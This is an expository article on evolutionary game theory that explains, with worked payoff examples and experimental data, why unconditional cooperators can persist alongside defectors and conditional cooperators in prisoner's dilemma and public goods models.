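# Why unconditional cooperators persist in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma models with mixed behavioural types

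## The prisoner's dilemma, the behavioural types and how their shares change

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND, an American research institute, usually get the credit for discovering it. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with this story.

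In the evolutionary version, a whole population plays the game, and behaviour that earns more becomes more common. Players who always cooperate die out in the simplest models. In other models they survive alongside self-interested players and players who cooperate only with cooperators. In experiments, a few people also appear to cooperate whatever happens.

### Payoffs and forms of the game

Four letters stand for the payoffs. The table gives what the row player earns.

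| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Defection is therefore the better move whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get P each when they could have had R. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) gives an example with prison sentences, in which a lone confessor goes free (T = 0), two silent prisoners serve one year each (R = −1), two confessors serve three years each (P = −3), and a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses serves five (S = −5).

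Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. All the games below meet this condition.

Much of the evolutionary literature uses a simpler special case, the donation game. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. This makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, these are 3, 2, 0 and −1. A player gains exactly c by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever the partner does. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on the partner's move.

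The same payoffs can apply to different versions of the game. In the one-shot game, two players meet once and choose at the same time. In the repeated game, the same pair meets again with some probability w after each round, so a move now can affect how the partner behaves later. In the sequential game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Chavalarias, in *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, gives a sequential example in which someone posts a message on a friend's blog and the friend may or may not answer.

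The public goods game is the group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players can each contribute 1 and the factor is 2. If all contribute, each gets back 2 and is 1 better off. But each player gets back only 0.5 from their own contribution, so anyone who withholds it is 0.5 better off, however many of the others contribute. The dilemma exists when the factor is above 1 and below the number of players. Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020) point out in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* that once the factor exceeds the number of players, each player gets back more from their own contribution than they put in, and the population moves to full cooperation.

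### Types and actions

An action is one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect). A type is a rule for choosing a move in every situation the player may face. The table shows how five types would play four rounds against a partner whose moves are C, D, D, C.

| Type | Rule | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (altruist) | Cooperates whatever others do | C, C, C, C |
| Conditional cooperator (reciprocator) | Cooperates if others do, or more often the more others do | C, C, D, D |
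| Defector | Always defects | D, D, D, D |
| Selfish agent | Does whatever pays it best | D, D, D, D, if it cannot influence the partner |
| Punishing cooperator | Always cooperates, and pays a cost to punish those who do not | C, C, C, C, with a punishment after rounds two and three |

The conditional cooperator in the table plays tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Conditional cooperators can follow other rules, such as raising or lowering their contribution with the group's average in a public goods game.

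Experimenters observe actions and have to infer types, which is hard because a single cooperative move in a one-shot game could come from an unconditional cooperator or from a conditional cooperator who expects the partner to cooperate. The two behave differently only when the partner defects or they expect a defection. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that people often cooperate even in anonymous one-shot games where defecting would earn them more money. This is good evidence that not everyone maximises money, but much weaker evidence that some people cooperate unconditionally.

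Defectors and selfish agents are also easy to confuse, since they often make the same moves. They differ in Chavalarias's sequential game, where a defector always opens with D but a selfish agent opens with whichever move has the higher expected payoff. Suppose T = 1, R = 0.75, P = 0.25 and S = 0, and a selfish agent moves first against a stranger. Unconditional cooperators always answer with C, conditional cooperators match the first move, and selfish agents answer with D. In a population of 20% unconditional cooperators, 40% conditional cooperators and 40% selfish agents, opening with C earns 0.75 from the first two groups and nothing from the third, an average of 0.45. Opening with D earns 1 from the unconditional cooperators and 0.25 from everyone else, an average of 0.40, so the selfish agent opens with C. If conditional cooperators fall to 30% and selfish agents rise to 50%, the averages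 become 0.375 and 0.40, and it opens with D. With these payoffs, a selfish agent switches from C to D when the share of conditional cooperators falls below a third.

The selfish agents in Bowles and Gintis (2003), *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, are calculating in the same way. They belong to groups whose members work for a shared output, and each weighs the effort it saves by shirking against the risk that the others will expel it. If the group has enough punishers, selfish members do not shirk at all.

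Authors name the behavioural types differently. In Bowles and Gintis's model, "Reciprocators" and "Cooperators" both work whether or not others do, but only Reciprocators punish. In Chavalarias's model, a reciprocator is a conditional cooperator who answers defection with defection but does not otherwise punish.

Requejo-Martínez defines altruism by its effects, a cost to the actor and a benefit to the recipient, regardless of motive. Whether an act is altruistic then depends on the time frame. Helping a partner who will probably return the favour is altruistic if only immediate payoffs are counted, but selfish if lifetime payoffs are. Biologists argued for years over whether "reciprocal altruism" was really altruism, and Requejo-Martínez thinks the two sides were mostly using different time frames.

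### How shares change

The standard rule for change is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is that type's average payoff, and φ is the average payoff of everyone. A type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation describes a very large, well-mixed population, where every player is equally likely to meet every other. Growth can stand for reproduction, with payoffs as numbers of offspring, or for learning, with people switching to behaviours that earn more.

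One generation is easy to work out by hand, for example in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, when half the population are unconditional cooperators and half are defectors.

- A cooperator receives 3 in half of its encounters and pays 1 in all of them, so it averages 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
- A defector receives 3 in half of its encounters and pays nothing, so it averages 1.5.
- The population average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.
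- The cooperators' share changes by 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, and the defectors' share by 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.25.

If one generation counts as one unit of time, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 25%, though this is approximate because the equation runs continuously. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 because fewer cooperators are left to provide benefits. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, stresses that selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every step, yet lowers the population's average payoff.

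The share xᵢ multiplies everything on the right-hand side of the equation, so a type whose share reaches zero stays at zero unless mutation or a newcomer from outside brings it back. If two types earn the same payoff, the equation keeps the ratio of their shares constant. This happens whenever unconditional and conditional cooperators live together without defectors, since both then always cooperate. In a finite population, chance still changes their shares, a process biologists call neutral drift.

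The replicator equation is only one model of how behaviour spreads. Simulations of individual agents need an update rule, which sets when an agent changes its behaviour and whom it copies. Results can be quite different if, for instance, agents copy only their most successful neighbour.

### How strong the dilemma is

Authors choose their payoffs freely, so a mechanism that rescues cooperation in one paper may simply have faced an easier game than a mechanism that fails in another. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, use two ratios that make such games comparable:

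- temptation ratio = (T − R)/(R − P)
- risk ratio = (P − S)/(R − P)

The temptation ratio measures how much a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the risk ratio measures how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both divide this amount by R − P, how much more a player earns from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The dilemma is stronger when the ratios are larger.

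For the plain game in a large well-mixed population, the differences T − R and P − S are enough, and dividing them by R − P adds almost nothing. Ito and Tanimoto explain that the differences are no longer enough once something like reciprocity enters. In a repeated game, for example, a player who defects gains T − R once and may then lose R − P in every later round. The temptation ratio is the number of lost rounds that would cancel the gain.

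Four sets of payoffs show how the scale works. The first comes from an experiment reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), which paid volunteers in euro cents.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Temptation ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment of Grujić and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0 |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
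| Sequential game of Chavalarias, one setting | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prison sentences | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The experiment used a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which P equals S. In this game, a player who faces a defector earns zero whether they cooperate or defect. An unconditional cooperator surrounded by defectors would therefore earn almost as much as the defectors do, and selection against it would be very slight. In the donation game, it would earn a full unit less than the defectors, however rare it was.

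Chavalarias's payoffs have the same ratios as those of the donation game. Multiplying his four payoffs by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the donation game's 3, 2, 0 and −1. When both games are played once and simultaneously, a population under the replicator equation follows the same path in each, but at a quarter of the speed in his version. In any donation game both ratios equal c/(b − c), so the dilemma grows without limit as the benefit b shrinks towards the cost c. Chavalarias sets R = 1 − P, so both ratios equal P/(1 − 2P), which is 0.5 at P = 0.25, 0.75 at P = 0.3 and 4.5 at P = 0.45.

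Arefin and colleagues caution that these ratios have no obvious counterpart in games with more than two players. But the simple public goods game allows a reasonable substitute, because the gain from holding back does not depend on what the others do. In the group of four above, holding back gains 0.5 and full cooperation is worth 1 to each member, so both ratios are again 0.5. With this extension, models of reciprocity, partner choice, expulsion and the other mechanisms can be placed on one scale and compared by how strong a dilemma each mechanism withstands.

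The signs of the ratios matter as well as their size, because they determine the class of game. Both are positive in a strict prisoner's dilemma. If only the risk ratio is negative, the game is a snowdrift game, also known as chicken. Cooperators then do better than defectors when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at a stable coexistence point, a mix in which all the types earn the same. If only the temptation ratio is negative, the game is a stag hunt, whose coexistence point is unstable. Populations with more cooperators than this move to full cooperation, and those with fewer move to full defection. The set of starting mixes that lead to a given end state is its basin of attraction. If both ratios are negative, cooperating always earns more than defecting. Mechanisms that sustain cooperation often work by turning a prisoner's dilemma into one of these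 other classes of game.

The scale is a less reliable guide to how people behave. Arefin and colleagues write that volunteers correctly perceive how strong a dilemma is and act on it. Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs in three experiments with 1,993 participants and found support for only part of this claim. Cooperation rose consistently with the gain from mutual cooperation. The loss from cooperating with a defector made no systematic difference, and a higher temptation to defect clearly reduced cooperation only when the same people played several games with different payoffs.

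A player who cared only about money would have defected in every one of those games, and selection in the simplest evolutionary model also favours defection. Nowak's cooperators earn less than defectors in any mixed population and eventually vanish. Conditional cooperation is easier to explain, since it can be profitable when partners meet again. In *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*, Chavalarias describes unconditional cooperators as one of the most puzzling findings of the experiments. Grujić and colleagues found a few among their 169 volunteers who cooperated in every round whatever their neighbours did. The weak payoffs made this cost less than it would have in a strict dilemma, but in any given round such a player would still have earned 3 cents more from each cooperating neighbour by defecting.

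## Why unconditional cooperators should disappear, and the assumptions this rests on

Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population whose other members are all defectors. Partners meet at random, so any player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs are:

- cooperator: xR + (1 − x)S
- defector: xT + (1 − x)P

Subtracting the cooperator's payoff from the defector's gives the payoff gap:

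gap = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

In a prisoner's dilemma T is above R and P is above S, so the gap is positive at every mix. It is a weighted average of T − R and P − S, and so it never falls below the smaller of them. With two types, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) × gap

Cooperators therefore decline from any starting share below 100%. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, and a population that starts with 50% cooperators has 1% after about 4.6 units of time.

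While cooperators are common, most of the payoff gap comes from the temptation T − R. Once they are rare, nearly all of it comes from P − S, so the risk ratio determines how fast the last of them vanish. If R − P is the unit of payoff, rare cooperators in the donation game halve their share every 1.4 units of time. In a weak prisoner's dilemma, where P equals S, the gap shrinks along with the cooperators, so they still go extinct but far more slowly. With the payoffs that Grujić and colleagues used, a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 235 units.

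### The five assumptions

The table lists the simplifying assumptions behind this derivation and the mechanisms that drop each one.

| Assumption | What it requires | What drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Other players behave the same way towards cooperators and defectors | Reciprocity in repeated games; altruistic preferences that others can recognise |
| Equal partners | Both types meet the same number and mix of partners | Partner choice; expulsion from groups |
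| Growth from the game alone | Only payoffs decide how fast a type reproduces | Different intrinsic growth rates |
| One population, one copying rule | Everyone mixes with everyone and copies success in the same way | Mixed copying rules |
| No mutation or chance | Types breed true, and luck averages out | Mutation; small populations |

Under these assumptions, adding a third type cannot by itself protect the cooperators. Let q be the probability that a partner cooperates. Cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners and are treated the same way by them, so q is the same for both, and a defector's expected payoff exceeds a cooperator's by q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S). A new type can change q, but this difference stays positive.

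Game theorists call a strategy strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more at every mix of types in the population. In the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, so a strictly dominated type always dies out if all types are present at the start. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* states this as a theorem. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, explain that the result holds for a much wider class of copying processes, those in which types with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates. They also show that dominated types can survive when the way people choose whom to copy favours rare or common behaviour.

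It takes a difference in treatment or in partners to change the sign of the gap. Suppose a share z of the population can tell the two types apart, cooperating with cooperators and defecting on defectors. If y is the share of defectors, the gap becomes

gap = x(T − R) + y(P − S) − z(R − P)

Dividing by R − P shows that unconditional cooperators out-earn defectors once z exceeds x times the temptation ratio plus y times the risk ratio. Discriminating players must therefore make up more than a third of the population if both ratios are 0.5, and more than 82% if both are 4.5. To persist, unconditional cooperators must also keep up with the discriminating players, who do at least as well because they avoid the loss from cooperating with defectors.

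### Growth that does not come from the game

In the replicator equation, two types that never played the game would reproduce equally fast. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, argue that many natural systems probably violate this assumption, and that cooperators can survive as a result. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, with which ecologists model interacting species. These equations track the numbers of each type, here n_C cooperators and n_D defectors, instead of their shares:

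- growth per cooperator = r_C + R·n_C + S·n_D
- growth per defector = r_D + T·n_C + P·n_D

The intrinsic growth rates r_C and r_D are the rates at which each type would grow if it interacted with nobody. The payoffs measure how much each encounter speeds up or slows down growth. With n for the total population, the share of cooperators changes as follows:

dx/dt = n·x(1 − x) × [(r_C − r_D)/n − gap]

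If the intrinsic rates are equal, this equation reduces to the replicator equation, apart from its speed. The same is true if the population grows without limit, because the first term in the brackets then goes to zero. In a bounded population, however, a growth advantage for cooperators counteracts the payoff gap and can outweigh it.

Tarnita and Traulsen's example has T = 1, R = −3, P = −4 and S = −5. The temptation ratio is 4 and the risk ratio is 1, so the dilemma is strong. Let the defectors' intrinsic growth rate be 1. On their own, defectors settle at a density of 1/4, where crowding exactly cancels their growth. Encounters with these defectors reduce a lone cooperator's growth rate by 5 × 1/4 = 1.25, so cooperators can spread only if their intrinsic rate is more than 25% higher than the defectors'. With a rate of 1.5, cooperators settle at a stable 18% of the population, and with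 a rate of 2, at 37.5%.

The threshold of 1.25 is S/P. The temptation to exploit cooperators affects how common cooperators become, but not whether they can spread when rare. The two dilemma ratios do not determine the threshold either. Lowering all four payoffs by 4 leaves both ratios unchanged, but cooperators would then need an advantage of only 12.5% because there would be fewer defectors.

Tarnita and Traulsen use baker's yeast as a real example. Some yeast cells make an enzyme, invertase, that breaks table sugar down into glucose. Making the enzyme uses up resources, and 99% of the glucose drifts away to other cells. In the laboratory, cells with and without the enzyme coexisted stably, although biologists who saw this as a prisoner's dilemma had expected the cells without it to take over. The 1% of glucose that producers keep gives them a considerable growth advantage when they are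 rare and table sugar is the only food. *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes in eco-evolutionary population dynamics* separates the effects of intrinsic growth differences from those of interactions in published data on microbes and cancer cells. Intrinsic differences dominated in some systems and interactions in others.

This arguably removes the dilemma rather than solving it, because a rare producer does better than the non-producers around it once everything that affects growth is counted. Tarnita and Traulsen agree, and consider it misleading to keep calling the two types cooperators and defectors. They also accept that the replicator equation may suit human social behaviour as well as any alternative. To explain human altruists this way, one would have to show that altruists gain something outside the game that defectors do not, and there is no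 obvious candidate in the experiments with money payoffs.

### Mutation

In these models, mutation means any change from one type to another that doesn't depend on success. Among people, it can be a learning error or an innovation, as *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* describes. Even a low mutation rate keeps a losing type from disappearing.

Suppose that a fraction μ of defectors' offspring become cooperators in each generation, and that cooperators leave a fraction s fewer offspring than defectors. While cooperators are rare, mutation adds about μ to their share x each generation, and selection removes about sx. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

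x = μ/s

With a mutation rate of 0.001 and a selective disadvantage of 0.05, cooperators settle at 2% of the population. This is 20 times the mutation rate because selection takes about 20 generations to remove a typical mutant line, and the descendants of earlier mutants accumulate in the meantime.

This is the baseline against which to judge any richer explanation of rare altruists. If a model produces 2% unconditional cooperators with these values, mutation alone is enough to account for them. Lowering the mutation rate is a good way to test whether selection maintains them. If mutation is their only source, halving μ halves their share, but if selection maintains them at a coexistence point, their share hardly changes.

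The baseline also depends on the strength of the dilemma, because s comes from the payoff gap. When cooperators are rare, s is close to a fixed multiple of P − S in a strict dilemma, but in a weak dilemma, where P equals S, it is proportional to x. If s equals 0.05x, mutation balances selection when μ = 0.05x², and the same mutation rate maintains about 14% cooperators instead of 2%. A few cooperators are therefore much less surprising in a weak dilemma.

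Requejo-Martínez uses a lower benchmark for the contribution of mutation, μ/2 for two types and μ/n for n types, where μ is now the chance that an offspring takes a type at random. He reports that altruists exceed this benchmark once the population also includes parasites, provided that altruism carries a small penalty and parasitism a large one. But μ/n counts only the mutants born in a single generation. It equals the full mutation-selection balance only if those mutants leave no offspring, so part of the excess may be descendants of earlier mutants.

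Human mutation rates may be high. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that players often switched between cooperating and defecting even when all four neighbours had just made the same choice as they had. The rate fell over time but remained substantial. In *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) observe that much of the theory assumes new strategies appear only rarely. At μ = 0.01 and s = 0.05, the baseline would already be 20%. However, the experimental rates do not translate directly into μ, because they describe changes of action rather than of type.

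### Chance

In a finite population, a type that selection works against can still take over by chance. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, worked out how often this happens when selection is weak. One of their examples has T = 11, R = 10, P = 2 and S = 1. By their formula, with 30 players and selection as weak as in their simulations, a single cooperator among defectors has a 3.2% chance of taking over, compared with 3.3% for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

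Mutation and chance together still favour defectors. With only two types, cooperators are more common over the long run only if R + S is greater than T + P, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma. Antal and colleagues found that this condition applies at any mutation rate.

In a finite population, a third type can reverse this ranking. Antal and colleagues add loners, who do not take part in the game, and both players get 0 in any encounter with a loner. If mutation is rare, the population usually consists of a single type, and occasionally a mutant takes over. Cooperators replace loners more easily than defectors do, because cooperators earn 10 from one another while defectors earn only 2. This advantage outweighs the cooperators' losses to defectors, but only slightly. With the same weak selection, their formula gives long-run averages of 37% cooperators, 35% defectors and 27% loners.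 If more than about two mutants appear per generation in the whole population, defectors are again the most common type.

### Forms of persistence

A statement that unconditional cooperators "survive" in a model can mean quite different things.

| Form | What happens to the shares | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable coexistence point | They return to the same mix after a small disturbance | A change in payoffs that removes the point, or very bad luck |
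| Cycles | The types rise and fall in turn | A low point at which the last members of a type die out by chance |
| Neutral drift | They wander, because the types earn the same | Chance loss of one type, or a small difference in costs |
| Mutation supply | Cooperators stay near μ/s | An end to mutation |
| Slow transient | Cooperators decline too slowly for anyone to notice | Time |

*Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) links coexistence points in ecological models to equilibria in game theory at which players use every strategy with positive probability. Population shares can stay near a coexistence point only if it is stable, because any disturbance grows at an unstable one.

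The forms can also turn into one another as the mutation rate changes. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) models cooperators, defectors and a third type that excludes defectors from the group. With little or no mutation, the coexistence point is unstable and the three types cycle around it. Above a critical mutation rate, the cycles disappear and every starting mix leads to a stable point. As mutation increases further, this point moves towards equal shares of the three types. Someone who ran only the high-mutation version might credit selection alone for the stable equilibrium.

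### Cycles and invasion in a bacterium

In *Behavioral heterogeneity in quorum sensing can stabilize social cooperation in microbial populations*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for coexistence in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They grew it in a medium whose only food was casein, a milk protein. Cells release an enzyme that digests casein, and any cell nearby can use the digested food. Cells control enzyme production through quorum sensing, in which each cell releases signal molecules and responds when enough of them build up. Every 24 hours the researchers diluted the culture tenfold into fresh medium and checked 100 colonies for enzyme production.

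The cultures began with only cooperators. After the first day, some cells had largely stopped producing the enzyme even though their main quorum-sensing gene was intact. Zhao and colleagues call these cells conditional defectors because they resume production when food is plentiful. After five days, mutants appeared that could no longer use the gene and so defected permanently. All three types coexisted from the eighth day on. Within each day, cooperators were common at first, then mutants increased, and conditional defectors increased towards the end.

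The cooperators in this system also punish the mutants by releasing cyanide, which the mutants cannot detoxify. In a strain that could not make cyanide, the mutants took over. When the researchers supplied the missing signal molecule, cyanide production resumed and the three-way mix returned.

Zhao and colleagues first modelled cooperators and mutant defectors alone, and this version shows why surviving is easier than invading. Groups of five play a public goods game in which each cooperator contributes 0.3, the group's contributions triple, and each cooperator pays another 0.3 to exclude defectors. Before the cost of exclusion, both dilemma ratios are 0.2. Each cooperator excludes each defector with probability p. The outcomes for three values of p were:

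- p = 0.1: defectors take over from any starting mix.
- p = 0.6: whichever type is common enough at the start takes over.
- p = 0.8: cooperators take over from any starting mix.

The payoffs at p = 0.6 explain the middle case. A lone cooperator in a group of defectors loses 0.18 on average, while defectors elsewhere earn nothing, so cooperators cannot spread from a small number. But if everyone else cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.3 and a lone defector, whom four cooperators are trying to exclude, earns only 0.02, so cooperators can persist once they are common. At p = 0.8, a lone cooperator among defectors just breaks even, with a payoff of 0.005. Simulations that start with half the population cooperating test only whether cooperators can survive, not how they became common.

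Adding conditional defectors produces cycles, at least when exclusion always works (p = 1) and conditional defectors never switch back. Among cooperators, a conditional defector saves 0.6 by neither contributing nor excluding. It loses 0.18, its share of the return on the contribution it would have made, and another 0.35 by monitoring its surroundings, so it ends up 0.07 ahead of the cooperators. Defectors beat conditional defectors because they do not lose 0.35 to monitoring, and cooperators beat defectors by excluding them. Each type loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. If cooperators cannot exclude anyone, defectors take over.

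The experiment supports this model less firmly than the matching pattern suggests. The researchers renewed the food every 24 hours, which could by itself make the shares rise and fall each day. In direct competition, conditional defectors outgrew cooperators only when the defectors made up less than about a quarter of the starting mix, whereas in a pure rock-paper-scissors game they would have won at any share. The cells could also change back into cooperators, which the cycling version of the model does not allow. The cyanide result is much stronger evidence, because removing the punishment ended the coexistence and restoring the punishment brought it back.

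Tarnita and Traulsen point out that a cycle needs all its types present at once, but mutants normally arrive one at a time. If paper reaches a population of rock, it replaces rock before scissors arrives, and no cycle starts. Unequal growth rates can also solve this problem. In their rock-paper-scissors example, rock has an intrinsic growth rate of 2.5 and the others 1, so rock and paper can coexist until scissors arrives.

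### What a simulation can show

Many of the models in which unconditional cooperators persist are simulations with a few hundred or a few thousand agents. Without mutation, a well-mixed population of this size nearly always ends up with a single type if it runs long enough, even if the model has a stable coexistence point. Antal and colleagues note that when two types each do better as the rarer one, the time they coexist grows exponentially with population size. Under neutral drift, it grows only in proportion to population size.

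*The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model* (2007) gives an example in which players gain and lose links. In small networks, random fluctuations could eliminate coexistence. When offspring took the opposite strategy from their parent with probability 0.01, coexistence could last indefinitely because this mutation brought lost types back. Mutation did not create the coexistence point, and according to the model's formula for large networks, it lowered the equilibrium share of cooperators.

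A finite run may also end before a slow decline becomes visible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are unconditional cooperators in a weak dilemma with the payoffs of Grujić and colleagues. Over the next 100 units of time, selection alone would reduce them to seven. Random variation in such a small group is far larger than that, so a single run would look much the same whether cooperators were heading for extinction, drifting, or at an equilibrium of 1%. Longer runs with larger populations and no mutation help to distinguish these cases. It also helps to start one run with more cooperators than the supposed equilibrium and another with fewer. If the equilibrium exists, their share should fall in the first run and rise in the second, whereas under slow extinction it falls in both.

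## The types found in experiments and what they earn

Experimenters can identify a person's type by asking for a complete plan, with a contribution for every amount the others might give, or by watching the person play many rounds and inferring the rule behind the moves. With complete plans, usually a few per cent of players are classified as unconditional cooperators. Estimates from observed play range from about 2% to 28%, depending on the cutoff the experimenters use.

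### Complete plans

Economists call the complete plan the strategy method. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) applied it to a public goods game in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, with 44 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot, and earned

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × all contributions

A player gains 12 tokens by holding back all 20, and each member earns 12 more when everyone contributes everything than when no one contributes. Both dilemma ratios are therefore 1, twice as high as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

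The students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with how much they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. A die roll determined which member of each group would contribute according to the table, while the other three paid their ordinary contributions. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6. If the fourth student had written 5 in the row for 6, that student gave 5 and the pot held 23. Any row could cost real money, and the group played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

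| Pattern in the table | Students |
|---|---|
| Rises with the others' contributions | 22 |
| Zero in every row | 13 |
| Hump-shaped: rises until the others give about 10, then falls | 6 |
| No clear pattern | 2 |
| The same amount above zero in every row | 1 |

The student in the last row gave a single token each time. None of the 44 students planned to give a substantial amount unconditionally. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others' average, and only 12% of their entries exceeded it.

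Later and much larger samples give similar results. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of this experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. About 61% were conditional cooperators, 19% were free riders (the usual name for defectors in a public goods game) and 4% were unconditional cooperators. This last class includes anyone who gives the same nonzero amount in every row, so even the 4% may include people who always give very little. Thöni and Volk call unconditional cooperation above the minimum "very rare".

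A prisoner's dilemma needs a much shorter plan, because the second player only has to say what they would do if the first player cooperates and if the first player defects. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, gave 232 Americans on an online job platform both this task and the public goods table. The prisoner's dilemma paid T = 30, R = 20, P = 10 and S = 0, which makes both ratios 1, as in the public goods game. Differences in behaviour between the two tasks therefore cannot come from the strength of the dilemma. They sorted the public goods tables twice, once by Thöni and Volk's rules and once with a clustering method that groups similar tables.

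| Task and rule | Unconditional cooperators | Conditional cooperators | Defectors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after either move | 11 | 134 | 78 | 9 |
| Public goods: same amount in every row | 7 | 184 | 32 | 9 |
| Public goods: cluster of people who give everything | 6 | 183 | 43 | 0 |

The shares of unconditional cooperators are similar, between 2.6% and 4.7%, but they consist mostly of different people. Only two of the 11 people who cooperated after either move in the prisoner's dilemma also gave a constant amount in the public goods game. Eight gave more when the other players gave more, and the last gave nothing. This may be partly because a choice between two moves is a coarse measure. Someone who would give 12 tokens to free riders and 20 to full contributors has to round both answers to "cooperate", and so looks like an unconditional cooperator.

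Seven people in the same sample had hump-shaped tables. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) models this pattern and reports that hump-shaped players can coexist stably with unconditional cooperators. Each of these two types made up 3% of Eichenseer and Moser's sample, which consisted mostly of conditional cooperators.

Players' complete plans do not always show conditional cooperation on average. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), players stated what they would do after seeing both, one or neither of their two immediate predecessors cooperate. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between the three cases, and players still cooperated a good deal after two defections. This is weak evidence for unconditional cooperators, because the average can stay flat if some players cooperate more after seeing cooperation and others cooperate less. Players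 also moved in sequence and could influence later players, so those who cooperated after two defections might have been trying to restart cooperation.

### Types inferred from play

Houser and Kurzban (2003) wanted to see each person make many decisions in a live game. Their working paper *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* describes an experiment with 84 University of Arizona students, who played in groups of four that changed after every game. Each student had 50 tokens. A token kept was worth one cent, and a token put in the group account paid half a cent to every member, so both dilemma ratios are 0.5.

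All four players first contributed at the same time. They then took turns seeing how much was in the group account, and on each turn the player could change their own contribution. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each turn, and only the final contributions counted. Games ranged from eight to 38 contribution decisions, and everyone completed at least seven games.

Houser and Kurzban then fitted a straight line to each student's decisions, with the average contribution of the other three on the horizontal axis and the student's own contribution on the vertical axis. They sorted the lines by whether they lay above or below 25 tokens, half the endowment:

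- Cooperator: at or above 25 everywhere (11 students, 13%).
- Free rider: below 25 everywhere (17 students, 20%).
- Conditional cooperator: rising from below 25 to above it (53 students, 63%).
- Residual: falling from above 25 to below it (3 students, 4%).

Kurzban and Houser (2005) published the results as *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, whose abstract gives only the 63% figure. Cooperators made up 13% of the students. Subtracting the 63% and the 20% who were free riders leaves 17%, but this remainder also includes the three students who fitted no type.

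That is still about three times the share in Thöni and Volk's pooled data, and the 50% rule probably explains much of the difference. A player whose line rises from 26 tokens to 50 satisfies it despite responding strongly to others. As a group, the 11 cooperators contributed 0.69 tokens more for each extra token in the others' average (standard error 0.21), in a regression that allowed for the limits of 0 and 50. At the end of a game they had typically contributed all 50 tokens, but their average was 37 and the lowest contribution was zero. Houser and Kurzban call them simply "cooperators". Other researchers have since used the same rule with a stronger label. *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, for example, calls a player whose line stays above half the endowment an "Unconditional Cooperator".

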